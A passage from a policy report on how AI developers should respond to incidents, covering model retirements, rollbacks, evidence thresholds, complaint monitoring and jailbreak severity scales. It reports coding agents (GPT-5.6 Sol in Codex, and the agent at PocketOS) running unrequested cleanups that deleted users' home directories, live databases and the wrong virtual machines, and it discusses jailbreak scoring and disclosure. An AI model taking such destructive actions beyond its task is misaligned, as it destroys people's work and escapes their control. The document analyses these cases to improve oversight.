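Engineers could easily restore GPT-4o because OpenAI still had the model. But some users had already lost work or felt they had lost a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 per cent described relying on it as a tool, often for work. One user who ran a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow".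 The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how most users felt.

The restored service also differed somewhat from the old one. In late September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to other models, that newer models now had better personalities and more settings for tone, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share probably understates demand, since most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose it. At ChatGPT's size, 0.1 per cent could still be several hundred thousand people.

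OpenAI gave two weeks' notice of the February retirement, and users had had six months to prepare, but the protest was larger than in August. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examines 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and finds that posting peaked around the retirement. The most common theme was how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether users could trust it. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 15 per cent were mainly about this and only about 2 per cent were mainly about alternatives. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28 per cent argued that nothing else was equivalent.

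People who had happily moved to GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag, so Wu's figures cover the protesters, not OpenAI's customers in general. The protest was also better organised by February, which may account for some of the increase. Still, restoring the model in August did not win back this group's trust. It may have made the second removal harder, because users had six more months to build work and habits around GPT-4o and had seen that a protest could succeed.

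### The files GPT-5.6 deleted

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026. The next day, technology investor Matt Shumer was using the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, when it began deleting files in his Mac's home directory, which holds his personal files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a second agent reviewing the work ran the delete command during a clean-up. Shumer stopped it after it had deleted most of the files.

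*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports similar losses from two other developers. Joey Kudish said the model finished the task correctly and then began a clean-up he had not asked for, deleting files from his home directory. Bruno Lemos said it ran destructive tests against a live database and emptied the tables.

Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained the most common cause in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Programs find a user's home directory by looking up a setting called $HOME. GPT-5.6 sometimes tried to change this setting to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox to confine it or the automatic review meant to block risky actions.

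OpenAI had some warning. It reported in GPT-5.6 Sol's system card that the model scored 0.83 on a test of whether models avoid overwriting a user's data, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Both scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, but it trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. During internal use, a staff member told the model to delete three named virtual machines. It could not find them, so it wiped three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work on one.

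The old instructions might not have saved Shumer's files, because the test concerned overwriting changes, not deleting whole home directories. But OpenAI could restore such instructions within hours, and it soon began doing something similar. Techzine reported in July that the company was updating Codex's standing instructions, directing more users to safer permission settings and adding safeguards. By August 20 it had changed Codex to check what a delete command would remove before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). The next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was also more careful in general. In OpenAI's simulation of its internal Codex use, it drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

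None of these changes could restore a deleted file. Kudish recovered his from backups he had made himself. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that two other developers had complained publicly of irreversible losses. OpenAI found only "a handful" of cases, so the total damage was probably small, but a faster fix would not have helped users who had already lost files and had no backup.

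An earlier case ended better because another company had kept copies. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in about nine seconds (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the hosting company, Railway, restored the data within an hour of Railway's chief executive stepping in, but that the recovered data had a three-month gap. PocketOS's founder spent a weekend helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. Railway then added a delay to the delete command, which gives customers time to cancel.

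### Copies that nobody can recall

Backups can restore lost information, but they can't retract harmful information that has already spread. X could switch off Grok's image editor in January 2026, but it could not reach pictures that users had already saved or sent to friends. A platform can look for further copies of a known image and remove them, but this only limits the damage, and the person in the picture may never know who still has a copy.

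Closing an account does not undo the release of written instructions. Someone who has obtained a pathogen design still has any copy they saved and whatever they remember of it. If a copy is hidden, the developer also cannot be sure the incident is over.

When a developer releases a model's weights, it lets anyone who has them produce any number of such answers. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, somebody leaks the weights of a capable model, and attackers use it to write prompts that get past the filters on another company's more powerful model. Nobody can withdraw the leaked model, so the second company has to withdraw its own. It gets a copy of the leaked model, uses it to train better defences, and later restores service. This repairs some of the harm, but the second company had to do the repair and its customers lost access, even though the leaked weights belonged to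 another company.

### When a rollback does harm

A rollback restores the old version's faults along with its good qualities. OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy" emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, so bringing GPT-4o back gave users a model that was, by OpenAI's own account, worse in this respect. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, an entry in its incident database, mentions eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. It is unclear how many of the alleged harms came after August 2025.

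Users can also resist the removal of a model because of the quality that makes it risky. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its withdrawal. This is a difficulty for developers, but it doesn't make the protesters wrong. Many complained about lost work or lack of notice, which are unrelated to emotional dependence.

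The GPT-5.6 deletions show how hard it can be to tell whether an older model is safer. OpenAI could have responded by returning everyone to GPT-5.5, and its tests in the GPT-5.6 system card suggest what users would have gained and lost.

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding overwriting a user's data | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Avoiding it and also completing the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.44 |
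| Staying within policy in mental health conversations | 0.820 | 0.991 |
| Staying within policy on emotional reliance | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| Staying within policy on self-harm | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| Answering clinicians' health questions, out of 100 | 51.8 | 60.5 |

In the mental health test, GPT-5.5 broke the policy in 18 per cent of its answers and GPT-5.6 Sol in less than 1 per cent. Ordinary failure rates are far lower, because all three policy tests use simulated users who try to draw out bad answers over a long conversation. Even so, a complete rollback could have protected a few programmers' files while giving many more people in distress worse answers. OpenAI could have avoided most of this problem by rolling back only Codex, if its systems allowed that. But GPT-5.5 also overwrote data in some of the tests, so this would not have removed the fault completely.

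Rolling back to an older version may not help if the fault predates the update. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too when it is unclear whether reverting would solve the problem.

A rollback can also break other companies' products. A firm that has built a booking assistant on the new model may have rewritten its prompts to suit that model or started using a feature the old one lacks. If the developer rolls back overnight, the assistant may misread dates or fail to call the booking system. The risk is small an hour after release and much larger after three months.

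Developers reduce this risk by offering fixed versions, often called snapshots, that customers can keep using while the main version changes. OpenAI did this only partly for GPT-4o. Its API offered the version then running in ChatGPT under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, and in March 2025 the company said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated snapshot. It removed chatgpt-4o-latest on February 17, 2026, and Wu found that it had still not provided a snapshot of the later GPT-4o. The newest snapshot dated from November 2024. Customers who had tuned their products to the later version had to move forward to a different model or back to a much older GPT-4o.

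### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have explained precisely why it can be worth paying to avoid an irreversible step. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered choices such as whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how valuable it will be in its natural state. The owner can develop preserved land later but cannot undo development. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. The OECD describes "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the owner will learn something by waiting.

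*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument in two periods. An open-weights release, with invented numbers, illustrates it. A company can publish a model's weights today or keep them private for a month while outside experts test whether criminals could use the model to cause serious harm. The model has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, in which case publishing it is worth 100 from the second month on, and a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it does 300 worth of harm. Publishing today adds a benefit of 10 during the first month. Keeping the weights private is worth nothing.

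| Choice | First month | Afterwards, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish today | 10 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 | 30 |
| Wait, but ignore the test results | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, and publish only if the model is safe | 0 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 | 80 |

If the company forgets that it will learn something, publishing today looks better, by 30 to 20. Once it takes the tests into account, waiting is much better, by 80 to 30. The option value is the difference between the two ways of waiting:

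Option value = E[max(publish, keep)] − max(E[publish], E[keep]) = 80 − 20 = 60

E means the average over the two possibilities, and max means the better of the two choices. In the first term the company chooses after it learns the answer, and in the second it chooses beforehand. Choosing afterwards can never be worse on average, so the option value is never negative. This holds even if the company isn't cautious, because the calculation uses plain averages.

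The option value depends on the quality of the tests. If the experts recognise only half of all dangerous models, the company has a 10 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous one after waiting. The value of waiting then falls from 80 to 50, and the option value from 60 to 30. If the experts learn nothing, the option value is zero and the company might as well publish today.

Fisher argued that this quantity is equivalent to the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's later theory of business investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the older measure, which is the value of learning if one waits, from the later one, which is the net value of waiting. In the example, the value of learning is 60. The net value of waiting, which is what a company needs to decide what to do, is 50, because a company that waits gets 80 but gives up the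 10 it would have earned in the first month and the 20 it could expect later.

### When waiting is the irreversible choice

In Arrow and Fisher's problem, the land stays as it is while the owner waits, but a faulty model that stays online keeps doing harm, much of it permanent. Their argument therefore often favours suspending the model, because the company can restart it next week but cannot undo an attack that the model helped with over the weekend. Similarly, a government can relax pollution controls that turn out to be too strict, but if it waits for proof before acting, it may be unable to restore a dead lake.

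Now suppose that the model in the example is already available through the company's API, with the same 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, leaving it online during the month of testing will do lasting harm worth 100. Suspending it for the month would deprive users of benefits worth 10. The average loss is therefore 20 if the company leaves the model online and 10 if it suspends it. In either case, the experts report at the end of the month, and the company can then restore or withdraw the model. Leaving it online provides no extra information, so the option value gives the company no reason to do so.

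That last assumption can fail, because a suspended model has no users to report new problems. If the company doesn't know what to test for, it may learn more from a small, closely watched group of users than from its own tests.

A suspension can also do permanent harm. A small business may lose its customers for good, or a hospital may lose a tool in the middle of an emergency. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it is meant to prevent. A developer therefore has to compare the permanent losses from a suspension with those from leaving the system running, not just ask which action its engineers can revert.

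Partial measures often reduce both the harm from leaving a system running and the harm from withdrawing it. The simplest form of option value theory allows only full development or none, and Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some of the theory's conclusions need to be modified when intermediate levels are possible. An AI company usually has several intermediate options. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI could have switched off Codex's full access mode until delete commands checked their targets, and left the sandboxed version running. Programmers who needed full access would have lost some time, and a few might have missed deadlines. But OpenAI had traced most of the deletions to that mode, so switching it off would probably have prevented further losses while keeping GPT-5.6 available to everybody else.

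## How much evidence should be enough to act?

Before a developer knows whether a suspected fault is real, it can estimate how much harm a needless intervention would do and how much harm a real fault would do if nobody acted. The ratio of the two estimates determines how sure the developer needs to be before acting.

### The cost-ratio rule

Let p be the probability that the harm is real, C the loss from a needless intervention, and L the loss from failing to make a needed one, minus the loss the intervention itself would have caused.

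If the developer intervenes, it makes a mistake only when the harm is not real, so its average loss from mistakes is (1 − p) × C. If it does nothing, it makes a mistake only when the harm is real, and its average loss is p × L. Intervening is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

| L compared with C | Intervene if p is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
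| 20 times | about 5% |
| 100 times | about 1% |

Doctors face the same problem when a diagnosis is uncertain, and Pauker and Kassirer (1975) derived the same kind of threshold in *Therapeutic Decision Making*.

Most of these thresholds are far below what people usually mean by proof. A manager who wants to be 95 per cent sure before suspending a model treats a needless suspension as nineteen times worse than leaving a real fault in place. That ratio might be right if hospitals rely on the model and the suspected fault is a rude tone, but it is hard to defend if the model may be encouraging people to hurt themselves.

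A company that follows the rule will often intervene needlessly. If its threshold is 5 per cent and a typical alarm has an 8 per cent chance of being real, about 23 of every 25 interventions will turn out to be unnecessary. The company shouldn't treat these as errors of judgement, but it should check that about two in 25 of the alarms it acted on were real.

Each measure has its own threshold of evidence. A rollback is usually less disruptive than a suspension, so it needs less evidence, and a prompt edit needs less still. The same reasoning applies to a classifier's cut-off, where each blocked request is a very small intervention.

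### From reports to a probability

To estimate p, a developer can start from how often such faults occur and then adjust for the new evidence. Suppose one update in 50 has a serious fault, so the odds that an update is faulty are 1 to 49. A tester then sends in a worrying transcript of a kind that is ten times as likely to appear if the update is faulty as if it is not. The odds become 10 to 49, a probability of about 17 per cent. This is well short of proof but more than three times a 5 per cent threshold for acting.

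A second, independent transcript of the same strength would raise the probability to 67 per cent. It would add much less if the second tester had looked for the problem because the first tester mentioned it.

Evidence that would have turned up anyway should barely change the estimate, however alarming it looks. Finding a jailbreak is often evidence of this kind. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by a Washington think tank, mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute needed only six hours of testing to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works on many different requests. Officials who heard in June 2026 that Fable 5 had a jailbreak therefore learned little about how dangerous it was. The minor software flaws that Amazon's researchers got the model to find were also weak evidence, because either a trivial bypass or a serious one could have produced them.

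### Why a long review argues for suspending first

The basic rule treats the decision as final, but a developer can usually make a temporary decision and revisit it after an investigation. This keeps some of the option value of learning more. The model below extends the rule to account for how long the investigation takes. It is an illustration made for this report, with invented numbers.

A review lasts T hours. If the harm is real, leaving the AI model on costs h an hour more than suspending it. If the harm is not real, suspending it costs c an hour plus a fixed amount F, however short the suspension. F covers things like broken customer software, lost trust and the work of restoring service. A needless suspension costs cT + F and a failure to suspend costs hT, so the developer should suspend during the review if

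p > (cT + F) / (cT + F + hT).

F doesn't count against a suspension that turns out to be needed, because the developer would have had to suspend the model after the review anyway. With c = 1, h = 9 and F = 10, the results are:

| Length of review | Cost of suspending needlessly | Cost of leaving a real fault on | Suspend if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11 | 9 | 55% |
| 8 hours | 18 | 72 | 20% |
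| 24 hours | 34 | 216 | 13.6% |
| 1 week | 178 | 1,512 | 10.5% |

If the review takes one hour, the fixed cost exceeds the harm that suspending the model could prevent, so the developer should leave the model on unless the harm is more likely than not. If the review takes 24 hours, the possible harm grows to 216 while the fixed cost is still 10, and the probability of harm needed to justify suspension falls to 13.6 per cent. This threshold stays above c/(c + h), or 10 per cent, however long the review takes.

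On these figures, the developer should suspend the update that has a 17 per cent chance of a fault if the review will take longer than about 12 hours, and otherwise leave it running. The longer the review takes, the more harm a real fault will do in the meantime. A complicated problem may well need a long investigation, but that is a reason to suspend the update during the investigation, although people often argue that it is a reason to wait before doing anything drastic.

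A slow review is still undesirable. At 17 per cent, the better choice leads to an average loss of 1.5 units with a one-hour review and 28 units with a 24-hour one. The wrong choice would add about 8 units in either case, so shortening the review prevents roughly three times as much loss as choosing correctly.

Reviews can also take longer than expected, so a developer that expects an answer within an hour can leave the model on, set a deadline, and suspend the model if no answer has come by then. OpenAI has a similar 30-minute rule for its most serious monitoring alerts, which makes sense because a question that half an hour of checking can't settle will probably take many more hours.

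If a rollback's hourly and fixed costs are each a tenth of a suspension's, the threshold for a 24-hour review falls below 2 per cent, provided the older version doesn't have the same fault.

The calculation assumes that harm accumulates steadily and stops when the model is switched off. In early January 2026, Grok's sexualised images were spreading quickly, and every hour of delay left more copies that nobody could recall. When delay becomes more harmful the longer it lasts, acting on less evidence is justified. But if an agent has already deleted a user's files, suspending it doesn't help that user. The calculation also assumes that engineers can find the right answer with the model switched off, which may not be possible if they don't yet know what to test for.

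### Counting complaints as they arrive

Some evidence arrives as a steady stream of complaints or flagged conversations. A team that checks the count every hour until it looks high will eventually raise a false alarm, because random variation alone can make the count look high. A team that instead decides in advance how many conversations to examine may keep counting long after the answer is obvious. The statistician Abraham Wald worked on this problem during the Second World War and published a solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

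Wald's test is a way of choosing between two hypotheses. For example, 0.1 per cent of conversations might normally lead to a complaint, and the team wants to know whether the rate has risen to 0.2 per cent. After each conversation, the team updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of everything seen so far at the higher rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. A complaint is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it doubles the ratio, while a conversation without a complaint is slightly less likely, so it lowers the ratio by about 0.1 per cent.

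The team stops when the ratio reaches one of two limits, which depend on the error rates it will accept. If α is the chance of a false alarm and β the chance of missing a real rise, the upper limit is about (1 − β)/α and the lower limit about β/(1 − α). With both chances at 5 per cent, the team concludes that the complaint rate has doubled if the ratio reaches 19, and that it hasn't if the ratio falls to 1/19. Reaching a limit takes about 6,900 conversations on average if the rate has doubled and 8,600 if it hasn't. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates would need about 16,000.

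A team can also derive the upper limit from the expected harm of acting and of waiting. If an update starts with a 2 per cent chance of being faulty, the team needs a likelihood ratio of about 60 to reach the 55 per cent threshold for a one-hour review, but only about 8 to reach the 13.6 per cent threshold for a 24-hour review.

Wald's test suits a question about a particular event, such as whether yesterday's update increased complaints. It is less suitable for monitoring that runs for months, because nobody knows when a fault will begin. If the team kept updating the ratio, months of normal data would push it so low that a new fault would take a long time to show. E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to solve this problem in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). The team adds the logarithm of each new likelihood ratio to a running total, but resets the total to zero whenever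 it would become negative, so that earlier normal data can't hide a new fault.

In the example, each complaint adds 0.693 to the total and each conversation without one subtracts about 0.001. At the normal rate, 1,000 conversations produce one complaint on average, which is too few to offset the subtractions, so the total keeps returning to zero. At the doubled rate, they produce two on average, and the total rises by about 0.39 per 1,000 conversations. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

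*Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) analyses how quickly such an alarm can work. If the height is the natural logarithm of N, false alarms will be at least N conversations apart on average.

| False alarms allowed | Alarm height | Conversations needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One per million conversations | 13.8 | roughly 36,000 |
| One per billion conversations | 20.7 | roughly 54,000 |

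For a chatbot that holds two million conversations a day, detection takes about 26 minutes at the lower height and 39 at the higher one. Waiting the extra 13 minutes reduces the false alarms the team has to allow for from two a day to one every 500 days.

Both heights are more cautious than they need to be, because Lorden's result gives only a guaranteed minimum. With complaints this rare, a standard approximation suggests that false alarms at the lower height would be several billion conversations apart. A team that could accept one false alarm per million conversations could lower the height to about 5.5 and detect a doubling after roughly 12,000 conversations, or nine minutes.

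### When everyone complains about the same post

These calculations assume that the team knows both complaint rates and that each complaint is independent of the others. If the normal rate is really 0.15 per cent, perhaps because a new button has made complaining easier, the total will drift upwards even without a fault, and the alarm set at 13.8 will go off roughly every two hours.

A surge of complaints on social media violates the assumption that complaints are independent. Suppose somebody posts a strange answer and the post spreads. Other people try the same prompt, get the same answer and report it. Some also report old conversations they hadn't thought worth mentioning. Twenty complaints in quick succession are enough to set off the alarm at a threshold of 13.8, and thirty are enough at 20.7. The higher threshold was supposed to make false alarms a thousand times rarer, but here it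 takes only ten more complaints to reach it.

When many people report the same bad answer, the team should look at it immediately, because it may be real and dangerous. But the number of reports doesn't show how often the model gives such answers. To find out, the team can grade a random sample of recent conversations, including those nobody complained about. It can also keep a small group of users on the previous version. If complaints rise equally in both groups, publicity is a more likely cause than the new version.

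User complaints can also stay low while a real fault is causing harm. People whom GPT-4o flattered in April 2025 had little reason to complain, and many of the people shown in Grok's pictures presumably never used Grok.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

With jailbreaks, the hardest part is often estimating L, the damage a bypass could do. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Anthropic said governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". In early July 2026, it published a draft standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

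The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do as much | Output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
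| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work and stays confidential | Already public |

An assessor adds four scores to get a jailbreak's initial level, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack as CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials as CJS-0.

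Assessors may raise the initial level but not lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced one very dangerous output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow. The jailbreak may also be impossible to fix soon, or may be more dangerous when combined with other known weaknesses.

The draft's main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Jailbreaking a model into finding it would have been rated high in December 2021, when the flaw became public and, by assumption, no other tool could find it. The same model behaviour is rated CJS-0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

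Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible, but it can understate the risk when several models are vulnerable at once. Suppose attackers learn to jailbreak five companies' models into writing the same new kind of attack. Each company could correctly score the added risk from its own jailbreak at zero, since attackers could use the other four models. None would then have much reason to hurry, even though attackers could do something they couldn't do the year before.

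The scale helps with L, but a developer still needs to estimate p and C. For illustration, suppose that each level is five times as serious as the last, and that missing a real CJS-1 jailbreak does as much damage as one needless intervention. The cost-ratio rule then gives these thresholds:

| Suspected level | Intervene if p is above |
|---|---|
| CJS-1 | 50% |
| CJS-2 | 17% |
| CJS-3 | 4% |
| CJS-4 | 0.8% |

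The more serious a suspected jailbreak is, the less sure a developer needs to be before acting, because waiting for confirmation is more dangerous. Anthropic's commitment doesn't quite follow this pattern. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations once it has confirmed the severity. This is reasonable if confirmation takes an hour, but would be a bad policy if it took three days. Confirmation might take only an hour when staff can try the reported prompt themselves, and Anthropic is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

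### Critics and rival scales

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay in a security newsletter, calls the four criteria a solid foundation but warns against relying on the score alone. It points to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and which many organisations used to decide what to fix first. The essay cites research finding that this was no better than choosing flaws at random, because the rating doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected system is. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS.

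The jailbreak criteria have a similar gap, because they don't cover where a model is deployed. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that can change a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot. A developer could therefore estimate L separately for each product. It might then suspend the agent the same day and leave the chatbot running while engineers prepare a patch.

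CNAS proposed a different scale four days before Anthropic published its outline. Its four axes are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released material is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique). Depth has no direct equivalent in the CJS scale. It depends on whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's long task, so it partly fills the gap that Resilient Cyber identified.

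The bigger difference is that CNAS wants the government to rate jailbreaks. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it. The government would then choose a response based on the rating, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. In June, this procedure could have produced the comparison with weaker models before the order went out.

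Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the CJS scale and want other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. They worry that companies grade themselves. Admitting to a serious jailbreak damages a company's reputation, so the company has a reason to score it low. They would let researchers appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include every such case in its published statistics. Eventually, they want an outside body to do the grading. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has experience of these disputes and may benefit from more outside testing.

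The ban on lowering a score only partly protects against this problem, because the company sets the four initial scores and can end the assessment at once by giving a zero for capability gain.

By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the four axes in the July draft, so the new system may well build on that draft, but the connection is unclear. A common industry scale would spare governments from translating between companies' private ones, though it wouldn't by itself stop companies from grading their own faults.

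### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

A figure such as 17 per cent is less precise than it looks, because it depends on guesses about how often updates go wrong and how much a transcript proves. L and C are guesses too. But a developer often doesn't need exact numbers, because it only has to know whether p is above the threshold. If staff think L is between 10 and 40 times C, the threshold is between about 2 and 9 per cent. If their estimates of p range from 15 to 50 per cent, they all have reason to act and don't need to agree on a figure. If their estimates range from 1 to 15 per cent, they should look for a measure with a lower C or a test that would quickly narrow the range.

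Staff can also check how accurate their estimates are. Before discussing an alarm, several people can each write down how likely it is to signal a real fault, then compare their estimates with the outcome later. If they rate 40 alarms at about 10 per cent, around four should turn out to be real faults. If 15 do, their estimates were far too low. This would work well for classifier alerts, which are frequent, but not for catastrophes, which are too rare for anyone to build up a record.

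### When the possible loss is enormous

If a model might help someone start a pandemic, L could be a million times C, and the threshold would then be about one in a million. Nobody can reliably distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in a hundred million, so almost any vague worry could justify a shutdown.

It helps to count only the harm that a shutdown would prevent. If attackers can get the same help from a textbook or another model, L is small however terrible the attack would be. A shutdown can also carry a small chance of disaster, for example if people defending a power grid rely on the model. These corrections make many alarming cases manageable, but not those where a model gives attackers catastrophic capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

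Constant alarms about such a model may mean the company should not have released it with its current safeguards. Suppose the company receives 1,000 vague reports a year, each with a one in 100,000 chance of being real, and L is a million times C. Shutting the model down for every report would cost about 1,000C and prevent an average loss of 10,000C. Following the rule would therefore mean nearly three shutdowns a day, which customers would not tolerate. The company would do better to restrict the dangerous subject before release, as Anthropic did with biology on Fable 5.

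When a company receives a single report of harmful behaviour after release, it can ask for evidence its staff can test, such as a prompt, a transcript or a description of the method. Meanwhile, it can take a limited precaution, perhaps blocking one narrow topic. It shouldn't demand a complete demonstration of a weapon design, which would be dangerous to produce and might come too late.

### Who sets the threshold?

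Since other people bear most of L, a company may not count all of it. If L is twenty times C but the company counts only a tenth of L, its threshold for acting rises from 5 to 33 per cent. This can happen without any dishonesty, because staff hear from angry customers every day and may never meet the victims of a cyberattack.

Outsiders often can't tell what thresholds companies use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be difficult to set and evaluate. A precise threshold would be little better than none if no evidence supported it.

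A company can also keep p low by not looking at the evidence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help people who sue it. It is unclear whether this explains the lack of a further reply from xAI, since a badly run inbox would have the same effect.

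*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies publish common hazard levels within six months and set the safeguards required at each. Its models are nuclear sites and biological laboratories. This would take one important decision away from the companies, though the proposal deals more with safeguards than with what to do on the day of an incident.

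Governments are biased towards acting, because the public is more likely to blame officials for an attack they failed to prevent than for work that users lost during a suspension. If an official counts only a tenth of C, the threshold falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent. The June order may be an example, since the officials who issued it did not have to compensate anyone who lost access.

Companies and governments could publish their estimates of C and L, and the resulting thresholds, before an incident, leaving out details that would help attackers. Outsiders could then check whether the estimates were reasonable and whether a decision followed the published threshold. If X had published a 5 per cent threshold for sexual images made without consent, it would have had trouble explaining why it left Grok's image editor on for four days after Ofcom wrote to it.

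## What must be ready before an emergency?

A company that knows how much evidence it needs to act can still be delayed overnight because nobody on duty has permission to switch the model off, or because the old version no longer runs on its servers. O'Brien and colleagues address such problems in preparation, the first of their four stages. They want developers to work out in advance which dangers they expect, what would count as a sign of each, how staff will respond and who decides. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, credited this kind of preparation with reducing bureaucracy when the company repaired its Bing chatbot after complaints from users.

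### Triggers and the people who act on them

A written trigger ties an observation to an action. In the 2023 paper's example, the danger is that a model makes biological weapons easier to design. The trigger is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes similar skills to design. Staff then call an emergency meeting and move everyone except safety-critical customers to the previous generation of the model. Including harmless organisms lets staff act before anyone has designed a weapon. But many legitimate biologists would also set off this trigger, so staff should use the meeting to check who is involved before they restrict anything.

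No list of triggers will cover every fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest training staff for problems nobody has predicted and giving them general severity levels, temporary measures to use during an investigation, and names of people to call. The plan should also cover what happens if those people can't be reached. A plan that depends on one executive may fail if the problem starts overnight, as Grok's antisemitic posts did.

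The paper describes some arrangements from other industries but does not recommend who should have authority. On Toyota's production line, any worker could pull a cord to pause production. Amazon's customer service staff can withdraw a product after reports of defects. In 2020, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused Covid-19 trials when a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the treatment had caused the illness. Either the company or an independent safety board could stop a trial. Restarting it required an investigation, a recommendation from the board and a review by regulators, which for AstraZeneca meant regulators in several countries.

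An AI company could copy this imbalance by making it easier to pause something than to restart it. But giving more people the power to pause means more needless pauses. The company could limit the damage by requiring more authority for more disruptive actions. One engineer on duty might revert a prompt or switch off a single feature, two might roll back a model, and a full suspension might need approval from an executive who has to answer the phone within 15 minutes.

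Some decisions are so urgent that they have to be automatic. But automation isn't always better. Security analysts sometimes let an intruder continue for a while to learn the intruder's identity and goals, and an automatic block would warn the intruder.

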